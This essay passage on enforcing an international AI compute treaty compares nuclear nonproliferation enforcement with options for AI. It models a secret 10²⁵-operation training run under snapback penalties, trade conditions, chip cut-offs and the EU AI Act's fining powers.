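Enforcement is easier for AI than it was in the nuclear cases when the violator is a company. Iraq, North Korea and Iran ran their own nuclear programmes, so nobody in those countries could punish the people responsible. A government that discovers an illegal training run at a private company can fine the company, close its data centre or prosecute its managers. The agency would then check that the government had done so, which is the idea behind Trager's certificates. It would face the IAEA's enforcement problem only if the government was behind the violation or refused to act.

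The concentrated supply of AI chips is another advantage. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies for many steps in making AI chips. Most of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A few governments could therefore put pressure on most of the world without a Security Council vote.

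That advantage could shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year developers need about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same level of capability, so a fixed limit on chips would constrain capability less over time. Smuggling is already a problem. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up.

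### Three and a half years against four months

The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran 1,296 days, or about 43 months, after the IAEA's first written report on Iran's violations. AI developers would make a lot of progress in that time. One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this length was doubling every 4.2 months. The following month, the AI company Anthropic put the figure at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

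At the slower of those rates, the length of the tasks an AI system can manage would double about ten times in 43 months. If systems could manage one-hour tasks at the time of the first report, they would be able to manage tasks of about a thousand hours, or half a working year, by the time the Security Council imposed the sanctions.

This is not a reliable forecast. METR, which developed the measure, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that point by May 2026. The longest measurable tasks are also mostly in software, and a system that can do them is not necessarily more dangerous. But the comparison does not depend on ten more doublings. The 322 days between Iran's first referral and the first sanctions would allow two or three doublings, or roughly a sixfold increase.

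The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. The agency's head can also tighten the technical limits immediately, for up to 30 days, without the Council's approval. These rules would remove procedural delays. But in Iran's case, most of the delay came from governments that wanted more time to negotiate, and that could recur under the draft because it sets no deadline for the Executive Council to agree that a violation has occurred.

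### One violation under four designs

Suppose a treaty adopts the limit of 10²⁴ operations and a defence ministry secretly uses 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with ten times as many. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips average half that speed, the training takes 47 days. Sixteen such chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, would need about 40 years. An engineer alerts the agency on day 20, and on day 30 its board finds a violation by majority vote.

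The table compares what happens if the ministry belongs to the United States or China with what happens if it belongs to a country that has no veto and imports its chips.

| Response | United States or China | Importing country without a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Security Council | The violator vetoes any penalty | Sanctions are possible if no permanent member protects it |
| Snapback of penalties agreed in advance | Penalties begin on day 60 despite its veto, if it ever accepted such a rule | Penalties begin on day 60, though its friends may ignore them |
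| Trade conditions | Partners must give up valuable business with a very large economy | It loses access to chips and markets, unless another supplier steps in |
| Chip cut-off by majority vote | Weak: one designs most of the chips, and the other already faces export controls and makes some of its own | Strong against future projects |

A referral would put the violation on record and allow a public debate that the violator could not veto. Whether the Council acted against an importing country would depend on that country's allies. The Council made no decision on Syria after its referral in 2011, but it imposed sanctions on Iran within a year of Iran's first referral.

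Snapback is the only one of these designs that could use the Council against a permanent member. The treaty would set the penalties in advance, and they would take effect 30 days after the agency's board found a violation unless the Council voted to suspend them, so the violator could not veto them. The United States and China accepted such a rule for Iran, but not for themselves. They might also fear that a rival would trigger the penalties with a false accusation, since one government's complaint was enough under the Iran rule. Requiring a finding by the board first would reduce that risk.

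Trade conditions don't depend on the Council, because each government applies them through its own customs and licensing laws. They would work well against a country that needs foreign chips and customers. To apply them to the United States, other countries would have to stop buying American AI services that their companies use every day. Many governments would probably look for a reason to renew the certificate.

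A majority vote to cut off chip supplies would bind supplier countries even when they disagreed. The other members could outvote the United States, but Nvidia would still have to obey American law. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so in principle they could stop new deliveries to the United States. But Taiwan relies on American protection against China and is unlikely to try. The cut-off would be more useful against Britain, France or Russia, which all have a veto in the Security Council but could not easily replace imported chips.

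In this example, all of these penalties would come too late to stop the training, which ends on day 47. A ban on new deliveries does not switch off chips that are already running. The penalties could deter the ministry beforehand or make its next project harder, but someone would still have to find the finished model and every copy of it. Smuggling could weaken even the longer-term effect. At about $31,000 a chip, the price Scher and colleagues give, the $160 million network could have supplied roughly the 5,000 chips that the ministry used.

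A built-in control could act faster. Belfield describes chips that need a regularly renewed cryptographic code to keep working at full speed. Withholding the code on day 30 would interrupt the training with 17 days to go, without anyone having to bomb a data centre. But every chip in the hidden centre would need this feature, in a form the owner could not disable. Governments would also have to trust whoever issued the codes. The United States and China would be unlikely to give a foreign majority an off switch for their military computers, although Scher and colleagues suggest that the two might give each other one.

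### The EU's power to fine companies

The European Union can punish an AI developer without the Security Council. Since August 2026 its executive body, the European Commission, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. A fine can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access to a model for evaluation. It can also order the provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

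The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Gomes explains that the Act presumes a model is capable of posing this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The European Commission can fine foreign developers because EU member states gave it binding authority in advance and because those developers want to sell to European customers. The US government cannot veto a fine on an American company, though it can threaten tariffs in return. A worldwide agency could copy this arrangement only if governments let it collect fines from companies on their territory, or if the governments of enough large markets agreed to exclude any company that refused to pay.

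The Act would mostly not cover the secret training run in the example. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to those that companies put on the EU market, and it excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.
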